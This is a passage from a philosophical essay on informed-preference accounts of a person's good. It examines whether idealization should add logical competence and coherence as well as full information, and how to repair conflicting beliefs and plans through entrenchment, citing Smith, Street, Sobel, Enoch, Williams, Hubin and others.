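Sobel doubts Smith's evidence for convergence, which is that moral arguments tend to produce agreement. In many historical cases, people agreed because they shared a religion or a moral education, because the losing side could not object, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to his arguments. Smith would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Sobel also finds it absurd that he would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose the ice cream flavour he likes, if rational people failed to converge.

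Smith now calls his defence of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, "Shinger" and "Shcanlon", who have each made their principles and judgments fit together and carefully considered each other's premises. One ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist, who thinks right and wrong depend on principles people could agree to. To say that one of them reasoned from bad premises, Smith would already need to know what is desirable, which their convergence was supposed to establish.

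### Street's coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street also bases a person's reasons on how that person's attitudes fit together, but she doesn't require people to converge. On her 2008 definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a person has a reason if and only if the judgment that they have it withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons.

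In Street's view, this depends on what follows from those other judgments and the non-normative facts. Suppose a violinist judges that she has conclusive reason to protect her hearing, and a club where she plans to work is loud enough to damage it. It follows that she has a reason not to take the job, whether or not she realizes it. Someone who places no value on hearing might have no such reason.

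Street can answer part of Lillehammer's challenge. She thinks that meeting some standards is part of what it is to make a judgment about reasons. If the violinist knew that only earplugs would protect her hearing and, with all this in mind, saw no reason at all to wear them, she wouldn't really be judging that she had conclusive reason to protect her hearing. This supports means-end coherence but not systematic unity, since Piet can value a hospice and a donkey sanctuary without any principle that covers both.

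The drawback of this view is that bizarre or horrible values can pass its test. Gibbard's example, a coherent Caligula named after the Roman emperor, aims only to make other people suffer as much as possible. He has no false beliefs and intends every necessary means to his aim. He ranks outcomes by the amount of suffering in them, so his preferences are transitive. They are also perfectly unified, since everything he wants falls under one general desire. If unity made desires rational, he would be more rational than almost anyone.

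Street calls such characters ideally coherent eccentrics. She accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people, but points out that he hardly resembles any real human being. A real tyrant probably also wants friends, admiration or a quiet old age, so his values taken together may give him very different reasons. We can also accept Street's view and still stop Caligula, since we have our own reasons to do so. Her conclusion is less shocking as part of an account of informed preferences, since Harsanyi also needed a moral reason to exclude sadism.

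In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares in the normal way about pain and pleasure, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will be as bad as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thinks this preference is plainly irrational.

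The man's beliefs are consistent, he takes the means to his ends, and he can rank his options transitively by how much they hurt on days other than Tuesday. He can be faulted only for a lack of unity, because nothing else he cares about explains the exception for Tuesdays. But the mother at the clinic also makes an exception, for her son, and few people would want idealization to remove it. Being someone's child surely matters in a way that falling on a Tuesday doesn't. That is a judgment about what matters rather than about structure, since two sets of desires can have the same structure when only one of them makes a sensible exception.

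Street considers a version of the case in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation for that day. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a 2009 post on the blog philosophyetc.net, she observes that his earlier and later selves would then effectively be at war. The post objects that such a change of preferences complicates the example. It does, because the apparent problem is now a conflict between what he wants on Monday and what he wants on Tuesday. All four grades concern a person's attitudes at one time, so none of them forbids this conflict.

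Smith's newer argument does count such conflicts against a person. He starts from the idea that we can rank members of some kinds by a standard internal to the kind, as we can rank parasites by how well they live off their hosts. He thinks the best agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do, even in somewhat different circumstances. An agent whose earlier and later desires conflict may sabotage himself, and other agents may get in his way. An ideal agent living among others like him would do better if all of them intrinsically wanted everyone to be able to learn about the world and satisfy their desires, and wanted not to interfere with one another. Smith concludes that anyone who lacks these desires is open to rational criticism.

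That would condemn both Caligula and the man who arranges to be in agony on Tuesday. But Caligula could accept that he is a poor example of an agent and ask why he should mind, just as nobody minds being a poor parasite. Even if Smith has an answer, he now rules out Caligula by requiring particular intrinsic desires, rather than coherence among the desires Caligula already has.

### Does coherence matter in itself?

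In *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and later papers, Niko Kolodny doubts that people have any reason to be coherent as such. If the man who won't set his alarm has good enough reason to catch the train, he should set it, and if he doesn't, he should drop his plan to catch it. Either way he has made a mistake about his reasons, and Kolodny sees no need to add that his attitudes also clash. Similarly, the evidence can't justify believing both that the train leaves at 6.40 and that it doesn't. A person who responded correctly to her reasons would therefore be coherent as a result.

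Alex Worsnip defends coherence as a separate standard, most fully in *Fitting Things Together* (2021). One of his arguments is that evidence can lead a person into incoherence. Suppose a doctor correctly infers from test results that her patient has a thyroid disease. A colleague who is usually right then tells her, wrongly, that such results don't support the diagnosis. She may now have good evidence for the diagnosis and good evidence that her evidence doesn't support it. If she believes what each body of evidence supports, she will think, "He has the disease, but my evidence doesn't show it." A defender of Kolodny's view can reply that the colleague's remark makes the diagnosis less certain, so she should no longer be confident of it. This is plausible in many cases, but it isn't obvious that misleading advice always weakens the original evidence enough to prevent the incoherence.

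Choices between equally good options raise another difficulty for Kolodny. Suppose a woman has as much reason to spend August in Norway as in Greece. She intends to go to Norway and knows that she must book the ferry today, but she doesn't intend to book it. Her reasons permit her to plan on Norway and also not to book the ferry. Only the combination seems wrong. Kolodny could say that she has a reason to drop her plan, because there is no point in keeping a plan that she isn't going to carry out. This is a good reply, but it explains her mistake by how the two attitudes work together.

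The dispute affects whether an account of informed preferences can require coherence directly. If Kolodny is right, coherence among intrinsic desires can only be a by-product of reasons for having those desires. Hume thought there were no such reasons, and supplying some would mean telling people what to want. If Worsnip is right, an account can require coherence directly, but his test for incoherence is fairly strict. Attitudes are incoherent when part of having them is being disposed to give up at least one if you see clearly that you hold them all. The man with the train to catch would surely feel this pressure if he thought about his alarm, but Piet can think about the hospice and the donkeys together at length without feeling it.

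Consistent beliefs and intending the means to one's ends are therefore candidates for the ideal on either view, whether they are standards in their own right or signs that the person has responded well to her reasons. Transitive preferences are also a candidate, as long as the person may leave some options unranked, because an account that allows circular preferences sometimes can't determine what is best for her. Systematic unity is not a candidate, because requiring it would change what people want for its own sake even when we have found nothing wrong with those desires. We also don't need it to criticize the restaurant owner, whose principle already contradicts her belief that she may dock the waiter's wages.

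## What justifies idealizing reasoning as well as information?

Someone can agree that consistent beliefs are better than inconsistent ones and still ask why a person's improved self should settle what is good for her as she is now. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch raises this question about every kind of idealization, including better information. We change the battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, and a watch with a good battery is more likely to be right. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong, and we would have no reason to replace a flat battery.

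Enoch's challenge applies to subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because she wants them. If her desires make things good for her, they are like a watch whose reading determines the time, and it is unclear how more information would improve them. If we inform her so that she will want what is good for her, we assume that something besides her desires already makes it good.

Sobel, who defends subjectivism, presents the challenge as a dilemma. Subjectivists have a natural reason to rely on actual desires, but actual desires often give absurd results. Idealized desires give better results, but subjectivists can't accept the natural reason for preferring them.

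Enoch argues that better results aren't enough to justify idealizing, because many different theories could in principle give the same results. A theory therefore needs something else in its favour. Sobel doubts that anyone chose the ideal for its results, since a person who wanted to rig a theory would be unlikely to pick an idealized self whose preferences are so hard to discover. Appealing to results helps even less in defending ideal reasoning than in defending ideal information. We can check an account's answer about the man and the petrol because everyone agrees that he shouldn't drink it, but there is no agreed answer about what Ana would want once she had sorted out her four beliefs.

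Colour is a better comparison for a subjectivist than the watch. Suppose that being red just means looking red to us. A tomato that looks grey under a street lamp is still red, because only its look in ordinary light counts. So our responses can make something true even if we ignore some of them. Enoch could reply that ordinary light is merely normal, whereas nobody has ever had full information. The comparison would then justify ignoring what people want when they are drunk or feverish, but not improving them beyond anything human.

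### The deliberator's interest

Williams faced a similar question about his own view. He allows deliberation to correct a person's factual beliefs and reasoning, but not to add concern for morality or for the person's own future. In a 1995 paper he justifies the difference by claiming that every rational deliberator already has "a general interest in being factually and rationally correctly informed". The man with the bottle would want to know that it contains petrol, but a selfish man may have no similar wish to become less selfish.

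If this argument works, it supports full information and logical competence directly. It probably supports imagination too, since Erik wants to know what his winter at the weather station would be like. It also gives Ana a reason to look for an error in her four beliefs, because they can't all be true. But it doesn't support systematic unity, because Piet can be right about everything and still give money to both a hospice and a donkey sanctuary.

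In *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, Sobel (2001) objects that Williams demands an argument from anyone who thinks rational deliberators are committed to morality, but gives no argument himself that they are all interested in being correct. Sobel accepts that such an argument might be available, perhaps from the idea that belief aims at truth.

His other criticism is more damaging. Even if everyone wanted to be correctly informed, this would show only that everyone has a reason to become informed, not that being informed is part of deliberating soundly. If all rational people wanted to see great paintings instead of cheap copies, nobody would conclude that sound deliberation must be done in front of great paintings. Similarly, the restaurant owner's interest in being right may give her a reason to find out what her principle implies, but we would need another argument to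 show that what she would want after finding out determines what she has reason to do now.

Williams also argues, more basically, that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. Sobel thinks we can't use this to decide which improvements to make either. A woman with no interest in counting blades of grass might acquire one through radical brain surgery. If a reason only had to be capable of motivating her somehow, the surgery would show that she could have a reason to count grass. Williams can exclude this case by requiring that she reach the motive through sound deliberation, but that requirement is what he was trying to support.

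Sobel finds more plausible a proposal by Rosati, who thinks a person's concerns should help determine how we idealize her. On Rosati's view, the fact that a person would want something under certain conditions matters only if she would care about that fact when thinking about it under the best conditions she can normally attain. This deals with the grass case, since few people would care what they would want after brain surgery.

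Rosati's test could justify all four idealizing conditions for some people. The restaurant owner would probably care what she would want after comparing her wage deductions with her principle. But somebody else might distrust long chains of reasoning and care more about what he would want after a week of prayer. Rosati's test would then seem to give them different ideals. This fits the idea that a person's good should suit her, but it doesn't show that logical competence belongs in everyone's ideal.

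### Wanting a thing as it is

Sobel gives a different answer in his 2009 reply to Enoch. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would make her unhappy. In an ordinary sense she wants to marry him, but she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she lost the desire on learning the truth, we might say she never really wanted to marry him. Subjectivists think that people benefit from getting what they want, so their own view gives them a reason to ask whether this marriage is what she wants.

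This answers Enoch's point about the watch. The idealization does have an independent fact to get right, which is what the marriage would be like. But whether the marriage is good for her can still depend on what she wants once she knows this. Similarly, the designer of Sobel's ice-cream test can cleanse the taster's palate without having a view about which flavour the taster should prefer.

Enoch was not persuaded, and in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* he returns to the complaint that philosophers who derive values from our responses rarely let all our actual responses count. Sobel had predicted that any reply would have to accuse him of relying on a non-subjectivist idea of what is good for us. The best support for that accusation comes from Hume's view that desires don't represent anything. If they don't, it is odd to prefer desires that match their objects more accurately. Sobel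 can reply that the inaccuracy is in the woman's picture of the marriage, which led her to want something she would not get. This reply gives subjectivists a reason to idealize that doesn't depend on independent values, though it doesn't prove that they must.

Sobel also rejects the other half of Enoch's dilemma. Enoch thinks subjectivists should start from actual desires because a person's good must suit her as she is. Sobel replies that we ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse their advice because the desires we formed after hearing it would feel alien. People often feel more at odds with a craving they already have than with a desire they would form if they knew more.

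His rationale clearly supports full information, at least about what the options are like. It supports imagination as far as that makes a person's picture of them more accurate. It also supports some reasoning. For example, the borrower wanted a loan that her savings policy would pay off, and by doing the sum she discovered that the policy would not pay off this one.

The restaurant owner is harder to classify. She knows what the deductions cost the waiter, so in most respects she wants them as they are. But another fact about the deductions is that her own principle forbids them. If she wants them only because she assumes they are consistent with her principle, Sobel can say that she really wants something else. His rationale then requires her to notice the inconsistency.

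Desiring things as they are doesn't require her to remove the conflict. Suppose she sees it clearly and still wants both the money from the waiter's wages and a restaurant run on her principle. She would be confused if she wanted a restaurant in which she had both, because no such restaurant is possible. But she can know that and still want each thing, and neither desire then depends on a false picture of its object.

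The same is true of Nora's circular preferences. She could spend a month in each of the three cottages, know exactly what they are like, and still have the same preferences. Each preference is based on an accurate understanding of the two cottages it compares. Excluding the circle requires another argument, such as that circular preferences can't settle which cottage is best for her.

### A more rational person

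Another answer is that we should rely on the preferences of a person's idealized self because that self is more rational. Sobel sketches a version in the spirit of Hume, on which reason discovers what is true and false, so desires formed with complete and accurate information are as fully influenced by reason as desires can be. He thinks relying on them is not ad hoc, but doubts that most subjectivists had this rationale in mind. Williams mainly asks for an absence of false beliefs, and Lewis asks for accurate imagination. If they had simply wanted to make people as rational as possible, one would expect them to ask for every truth.

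A more basic reason to doubt this argument for information is that people can lack information without being irrational. A man who buys a losing lottery ticket doesn't know the winning numbers, but that doesn't make him irrational. The man who mistakes petrol for gin isn't irrational for his mistake either. Telling him about the petrol improves his information, but not obviously his rationality. Being unable to imagine the taste of pineapple doesn't make someone irrational either.

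The argument works better for logical competence and the milder grades of coherence. Ana's beliefs can't all be true, and she could discover this by thinking. The man who intends to catch the 6.40 train but not to set the alarm he thinks he needs also fails to think well. Correcting these failures would make them more rational without giving them new information.

The justification for idealizing reasoning still needs a link to the actual person. Sobel reports that Lillehammer objects to this kind of justification because "rational" is itself a normative word. An account that uses it has not explained a person's good entirely in terms of her psychology and the facts. This is acceptable in an account of informed preferences if its purpose is to find out what a person would want, not to explain where all value comes from. But the account must then define "rational", since the word could easily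 include caring about the right things.

### Revising a confused practice

Subjectivists can also appeal to how people already decide what is good for them. Lewis, for example, appealed to our habit of imagining an option more fully when we are unsure about it. Enoch accepts that we do this, but thinks we do it because we believe, perhaps falsely, that some things are good independently of our desires. On his view, we imagine an option more fully to see its value better, as we might walk closer to a painting.

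A subjectivist can reply that our practice is partly confused, and that her account is a proposal for revising it. We would keep checking facts and imagining options, but give up the belief in independent values. According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that his objection doesn't count against this proposal, although he doesn't claim that the proposal succeeds. This is a large concession, because Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their accounts roughly as revisions of this kind.

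Our practice includes pointing out inconsistencies as well as gathering facts. When the landlord lets himself into his tenants' flats, a friend can say, "You told me nobody may do that." The friend expects him to see a problem without learning anything new about the flats. So if being part of our practice justifies keeping a habit, it justifies idealizing some logical competence and consistency as well as information. It gives much less support to idealizing unity, since people don't normally ask Piet what his donations have in common.

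But people also criticize one another's desires as cruel or petty. A reviser who keeps the whole practice keeps this moral criticism too. If she drops it because it relies on independent values, she has to explain why a demand for consistency doesn't rely on them as well. She could say that the landlord's friend appeals only to what the landlord accepts. That is a good reason for the distinction, but it doesn't come from the practice, in which people freely make both kinds of criticism.

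| Answer | Full information | Logical competence | Vivid imagination | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberators want to be correct (Williams) | A reason to seek it | A reason to seek it | A reason to imagine accurately | A reason to look for errors in inconsistent beliefs |
| The person would trust these conditions (Rosati) | For most people | For many people | For many people | Depends on the person |
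| Informed desires are truly for their objects (Sobel) | Yes | Yes, for what follows about an option | Yes, where it adds accuracy | No |
| The idealized person is more rational | Weak support | Yes | Weak support | Consistency and taking the means to one's ends |
| The account revises our practice (Lewis and others) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistency, but hardly unity |

Sobel's answer is the best argument for idealizing information, but it doesn't support requiring coherence. An account can justify requiring consistency by appealing to rationality, but that appeal gives little reason to idealize information. An account that requires both can combine the two answers, but it should treat information and reasoning as separate improvements, because a justification for one doesn't automatically extend to the other.

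### Procedural and substantive rationality

In *Reasons and Motivation* (1997), Parfit distinguishes two senses of "rational". People are procedurally rational if they deliberate in certain ways, for instance by reasoning validly and imagining the options properly. This doesn't require them to have any particular aims. To be substantively rational, they must also care about certain things, such as their own well-being.

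Williams discusses a man who needs medicine but consistently and persuasively denies any interest in preserving his health. If the man has no false beliefs and nothing else he cares about would lead him to take the medicine, Williams thinks he has no reason to take it, in the sense of "reason" that Williams defends. Williams adds that we seldom know all this about anyone, and that we may suspect the man really wants to be well. A man who did fit the description could be procedurally rational without being substantively rational.

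"Ideal reasoning" sounds procedural but can include substantive requirements. For example, if a writer says that an ideal reasoner would care about strangers and then concludes that people's informed preferences are generous, the generosity comes from the writer's definition of ideal reasoning.

Gibbard's coherent Caligula is a test case for accounts of ideal reasoning, because he can reason perfectly and meet every grade of coherence while aiming only to make others suffer. If an account excludes him, one should identify the step that does so. In Smith's newer argument, for example, it is the requirement that an ideal agent want others to be able to satisfy their desires.

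Some requirements, such as "treat like cases alike," are procedural or substantive depending on who applies them. Suppose the restaurant owner sees her inconsistency and decides that her principle protects cooks but not waiters. Her attitudes may now be consistent. If she gets to decide whether this difference matters, the requirement is procedural, because she only has to apply her own standards. But if the account assumes that no good reasoner would distinguish cooks from waiters in this way, the requirement is substantive, because it includes a moral judgment she didn't make.

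A requirement about imagination can have the same effect, as when an account makes Leyla picture every child on the waiting list equally vividly.

Some philosophers explicitly argue that good reasoning leads to morality. In *Moral Reason*, Julia Markovits defends the claim that immoral action is necessarily incoherent or inconsistent. If she is right, Caligula has made a procedural mistake after all, and an account that requires coherence would produce moral conclusions without assuming them. Sobel (2016) rejects her conclusion in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?* but praises her for making clear which steps an opponent must resist. Anyone who relies on such a conclusion should include the argument for it, because the word "reasoning" doesn't establish it.

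The objection that idealizing reasoning brings in morality therefore fails if the account requires only logical competence. When the owner infers that she may not dock the waiter's wages, she draws a moral conclusion from a moral principle she already held, so the account has added only the inference.

### Starting from actual desires

Some philosophers avoid Enoch's challenge by giving up idealized desires. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, observes that most defenders of desire theories of well-being now appeal to what people would want with better information. He argues that they should stop, because their reasons for this appeal are inadequate.

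On such a view, the owner's desires count as they are. If she wants the waiter's money for its own sake, she gains something by taking it, but if she also wants to live by her principle, she loses something too, whether or not she notices. A proponent of the view can compare the strength of the two desires without first idealizing her reasoning. But if she believes the principle but has no desire to live by it, the consequence she has overlooked makes no difference to how well her life goes.

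Hubin, in *Desires, Whims and Values*, also starts from actual desires, but his subject is reasons for action and he counts only intrinsic desires. In his example, Gil wants the attention of a woman called Gwendolyn. He learns that she likes muscular men and wants to buy a body-building course he sees advertised in a comic. The course won't work. Hubin says that Gil's intrinsic desire for Gwendolyn's attention gives him no reason to buy the course, because buying it won't get him her attention. We can reach this answer without asking what a better-informed Gil would want.

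Enoch asks why intrinsic desires should count when others don't. Hubin can reply that Gil wants the course only because he thinks it will impress Gwendolyn, so counting this desire as well as his desire to impress her would count the same want twice. This seems better than the view Enoch says subjectivists should start from, which also gives authority to Gil's desire for a useless course.

Hubin objects that idealizing can create desires that shouldn't count and remove ones that should. For example, a woman might love the taste of tripe but be put off by squeamishness if she vividly pictured where it comes from, even though she has no principled objection to eating an animal's stomach lining. Hubin thinks her actual desire gives her a reason to eat it. Sobel could agree here, since the woman already knows what eating tripe is like. The case counts mainly against theories such as Brandt's,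 which require her to picture every relevant fact as vividly as possible.

Actual desires can also explain some cases in which people seem to have wanted the wrong thing. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, imagines longing for his estranged brother's respect. A surgeon offers to force brain surgery on the brother to make him respect Hubin. Hubin may refuse and say, "I don't want his respect that way." Perhaps he wanted earned respect all along and described his desire too loosely. If so, he need not have changed his mind or learned what he would want under ideal conditions.

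In the same paper, Hubin explains how a reason for an end becomes a reason for the means, using "means" broadly. Climbing Everest is a means to climbing the world's tallest mountain because doing the first counts as doing the second. If the restaurant owner has an intrinsic desire never to make workers bear losses they couldn't prevent, then leaving the waiter's wages alone is, in this sense, a means to satisfying it. She has a reason to leave them alone even if she has never noticed the connection. Hubin says that the point of working out what it is rational to advise someone to do is to sidestep that person's ignorance and mistakes.

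Hubin's method gives us much of what logical competence was supposed to provide, without appealing to an idealized version of the person. But it works only if Ana also wants to live by her principle. She may not want to save every child she could save for €4,000, but only to do whatever morality requires. In that case, whether giving to the charity satisfies her desire depends on whether morality really requires it, and her other three beliefs don't settle that. Hubin's method therefore needs a moral fact here, while logical competence can show her that her beliefs conflict from those beliefs alone.

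Hubin later considers giving some desires priority over others. A person may have a craving she doesn't identify with, and he finds it hard to believe that such a craving gives her a reason to act. But he doesn't want to say that she has reasons only to pursue her values, because an innocent whim can also give her a reason. He therefore sketches a view on which she has a reason to satisfy any desire that doesn't conflict with her values. If fairness to her staff is one of the owner's values and docking the wages is only something she feels like doing, her desire to dock them gives her no reason to do it. The view then resolves the conflict in favour of her principle without appealing to what she would want if she thought about it. It can't do this if she docks the wages to keep the restaurant solvent and solvency is also one of her values.

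In a talk at the University of Michigan, Dale Dorsey argued that both sides of the debate had overlooked how different the roles of idealization in a subjectivist theory can be. He thinks subjectivism does require us to idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. In the owner's case, idealizing could mean informing her so that she forms better attitudes, or trying to work out what she values now, given that she has said conflicting things.

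Coherence has a role in the second task that it doesn't have in Sobel's rationale. It also matters which attitudes we are interpreting. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012), Dorsey argues that a person's good depends on what she judges to be good for her, not on what she desires. Judgments can contradict each other in a way that desires can't. If someone judges both that a job would be good for her and that it wouldn't, we can't simply accept both judgments in an account of her good. If the account is based on desires instead, we can accept that she both wants the job and wants to avoid it.

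But even on this approach, the owner's overlooked inconsistency need not affect her own good. Her principle is about what workers should have to bear, and she may have no view about whether living by it would be good for her. An account of informed preferences has to cover what she wants for the waiter as well as for herself, so it needs a reason for making her moral beliefs consistent that doesn't depend on her benefiting. One such reason is that inconsistent beliefs can't all be true.

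## When two attitudes conflict, which one is the mistake?

A person can know that her beliefs can't all be true without knowing which is false. Suppose Karin believes that her dentist's appointment is next Thursday and that it is on the 14th. Then she sees on a calendar that the 14th is a Friday. She has the day or the date wrong, and until she rings the dentist she will be less sure of both.

Karin also wants to go to her cousin's wedding and to a concert, and finds out that they are on the same evening. Williams's *Ethical Consistency* (1965) starts from the difference between conflicts of desire like this one and conflicts of belief. Discovering that two beliefs conflict tends to weaken at least one of them, while discovering that two desires conflict need not weaken either. The difference remains after the person has decided. Karin may be sorry to miss the concert if she goes to the wedding,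 but she won't regret giving up her belief about the 14th if the dentist tells her to come on Thursday.

Williams thinks that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire in this respect. A man who breaks a promise to his sister to drive a neighbour to hospital may be sure he did the right thing and still feel that he owes his sister something. If he had been wrong to think he had an obligation to her, he would have nothing to make up for. *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* connects this with Williams's distrust of ethical theories. He thinks theorists' attempts to eliminate conflict don't suit the motivations on which a person's reasons depend.

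### Obligations that conflict because of the facts

Williams considers only moral conflicts that arise from how the world happens to be. He sets aside the case of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go fox-hunting, because nobody could do both in any possible world. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, gives an example of the kind Williams considers. Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, far away, both at seven. If she had agreed to be at the airport at ten, she could have kept both promises.

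The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus made a similar point about principles in 1980, using a card game with two rules. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. Under both rules a black king beats a red four, but the rules give different winners when a red ace meets a black two. Marcus still calls the rules consistent, because two players could get through the whole pack without turning up such a pair. In her view, principles are consistent if people could comply with all of them in some possible world. Someone who faces a dilemma therefore needn't conclude that one of her principles is wrong. But she has a reason to arrange her life so that fewer dilemmas come up, as Mary could by keeping a diary.

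There is an argument that Mary must give up one of her obligations anyway:

1. Mary ought to go to the airport at seven.
2. She ought to go to the gym at seven.
3. So she ought to do both.
4. But she can't do both, and if someone ought to do something, she can do it.
5. So it is false that she ought to do both.

Line 5 contradicts line 3. Williams accepts line 4 and rejects the step to line 3. He says that a person who knows she is in this position thinks that she ought to do each thing, but not that she ought to do both.

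Beirlaen thinks this goes too far, because people often need to combine obligations. Suppose a pacifist's country requires him to fight or do civilian service, and he ought not to fight. He should combine these two obligations and conclude that he ought to do civilian service. Beirlaen would let people combine two obligations whenever they can comply with both. That allows the pacifist's inference but not the step to line 3, so Mary can accept both of her obligations without contradicting herself.

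Ana can't escape her conflict in the same way, although it also depends on a fact. Her beliefs that she must save a child in front of her (A), that distance doesn't matter (B) and that she needn't give to the charity (C) could all be true, but not if the charity saves a child for €4,000 (F). Mary has two duties and can't perform both, while Ana denies having a duty that follows from her other beliefs. Rules about combining duties don't help her, because she can't both have this duty and not have it. The restaurant owner and the landlord are in the same position, since each claims to be allowed to do something that their own principle forbids.

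If moral judgments are beliefs, at least one of Ana's four attitudes must be false, but if they are more like desires, the conflict shows only that A, B and C don't fit together given F.

### Why logic doesn't settle the repair

Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that what follows from a person's beliefs is a different question from how she should change them. A, B and F together imply that C is false, but any other three of these four beliefs also imply that the fourth is false. So someone who offers Ana a valid argument for giving to the charity has also given her the materials for a valid argument that distance matters.

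Harman adds that it can be sensible to leave a conflict unresolved for the time being. Our ordinary beliefs about truth lead to a contradiction when we apply them to the sentence "this sentence is false", and logicians still disagree about which of those beliefs to give up. Meanwhile, people still call things true and false, and avoid drawing conclusions from the paradox. Ana could also leave her conflict alone for a while if every repair seemed worse, although she would still have to decide what to do with her €4,000.

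Broome's point about the man who doesn't set his alarm applies to beliefs too. There are two ways to state the requirement that Ana violates:

- Narrow scope: if Ana believes A, B and F, rationality requires her not to believe C.
- Wide scope: rationality requires Ana not to believe all of A, B, F and C.

Under the narrow version, if A, B and F require her to drop C, then A, B and C equally require her to drop F, and so on for the others. Since she believes all four, she would have to drop them all, which is strange because dropping one would be enough. The wide version forbids only believing all four together, so she can comply by dropping any one.

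Kolodny objects that wide-scope requirements treat every way of resolving a conflict as equally good. Suppose a man believes that he ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to. He can reason from his belief to an intention to go, but not from his lack of intention to the conclusion that he needn't go, even though dropping the belief would also remove the conflict. Similarly, Ana could stop believing F because she would rather keep her money, but she wouldn't be responding to any evidence about the charity.

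Broome can reply that, besides meeting the wide-scope requirement, a person should believe what her evidence supports, and that this may rule out some of the repairs. In an account of informed preferences, full information does this for F. The charity does save a child for €4,000, so an idealized Ana can't drop that belief, but she still has to choose between A, B and C.

### Comparing the repairs

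A minimal repair removes an inconsistency without giving up more than necessary. Leaving full information aside, Ana has four minimal repairs, because dropping any one of her beliefs leaves three that can all be true together. One way to choose is by entrenchment, which the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and others developed in the formal theory of belief change. Suppose we could measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reluctant Ana is to give up each belief, and that she gives up the least entrenched one. The table compares her with two other women who hold the same four beliefs.

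| Person | A (child nearby) | B (distance) | F (charity works) | C (no duty to give) | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Her aunt, who worked as a nurse overseas | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.5 | C |
| Her neighbour, who distrusts charities | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.8 | F |

Ana stops believing that distance makes no difference, and keeps her money with a clear conscience. Her aunt decides that she must give. The neighbour decides that the charity must be exaggerating, but with full information she would learn that its figures are accurate. She would then have to keep F, and because C is the least entrenched of the other three, she would give it up and conclude that she too must give.

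Small differences in entrenchment can change the result. If Ana's belief in B had an entrenchment of 0.71 instead of 0.6, she would give up F. Once the facts about the charity ruled out giving up F, she would go back to giving up B. If the entrenchment were 0.81, she would give up C and have to pay.

Low entrenchment is also poor evidence that a belief is mistaken. Ana may cling to C because she wants to keep the €4,000, and hold B loosely because she has never known anyone who lives far away. Neither fact is evidence about whether distance matters morally. Someone who believes in independent moral facts should therefore ask which belief has the best support, not which one Ana would find hardest to give up.

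A subjectivist doesn't have that option, but she still may not want to count all reluctance equally. She could ignore any reluctance that Ana would disown if Ana knew where it came from. If Ana would be ashamed to learn that she believes C for the sake of the money, C should count as less entrenched. But this relies on another of Ana's attitudes, her disapproval of believing things because they are convenient, and that attitude could also conflict with others.

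Ana can also amend a belief. She might decide that A applies only when nobody else can help, or that distance makes no difference within one country. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, study a formal version of this for disagreements between people. In their example, one person would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another person prefers the opposite. George and Ozaki look for a weaker statement that follows from what one side says and is compatible with each of the other side's statements. In this example, the weaker statement could be that saving one adult and four children is at least as good as saving two adults and three children with no dogs. The second person can accept this if he made his choice because of the dogs.

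George and Ozaki prove that there may be no middle ground of this kind, and that there may be more than one. They study groups, but Ana could easily find more than one by herself. Each exception she considers adding to A or B is another possible repair, and several may seem equally natural to her.

### The order of the arguments

Ana faces her whole conflict at once, but people often notice conflicts one at a time. In the spring, Tomas plans to visit his mother every Sunday (p, with an entrenchment of 0.6), play in a Sunday football league (q, 0.5), and rest his injured knee (r, 0.4). Whenever someone points out that two of his plans conflict, he drops the weaker one. His sister tells him that the matches clash with his visits, and his physiotherapist tells him that he can't both play football and rest his knee.

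| Who speaks first | After the first conversation | After the second conversation | Plans left |
|---|---|---|---|
| His sister | Drops football | No conflict remains | Visits and rest (p and r) |
| His physiotherapist | Drops rest | Drops football | Visits only (p) |

If the physiotherapist speaks first, Tomas gives up resting his knee so that he can play football, and then gives up football too. He ends up with no plan to rest his knee, although nothing now prevents him from doing so.

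This is a fault in how he repairs his plans, and he can fix it by reconsidering all three together. He starts with the most entrenched plan and keeps each further plan that is compatible with those already kept. He keeps the visits, rejects football because it clashes with them, and keeps the rest. This method gives the same result whichever conversation comes first.

It works only if Tomas remembers what he gave up and still cares about it as much as he did. If he has spent two months ignoring his knee, he may have stopped worrying about it. An account of informed preferences can avoid this problem by having his idealized self reconsider his original plans all at once. The problem is harder to avoid when hearing one argument changes how much weight a person gives the next, because there may then be no fixed set of entrenchments to go back to.

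### Ties and incomparable attitudes

Reconsidering everything doesn't help if two attitudes are equally entrenched. Suppose Ana's beliefs B and C both had an entrenchment of 0.6. She could give up B and keep her money, or give up C and conclude that she must send it to the charity. She could make her beliefs consistent by tossing a coin, but she wouldn't learn which one had been mistaken.

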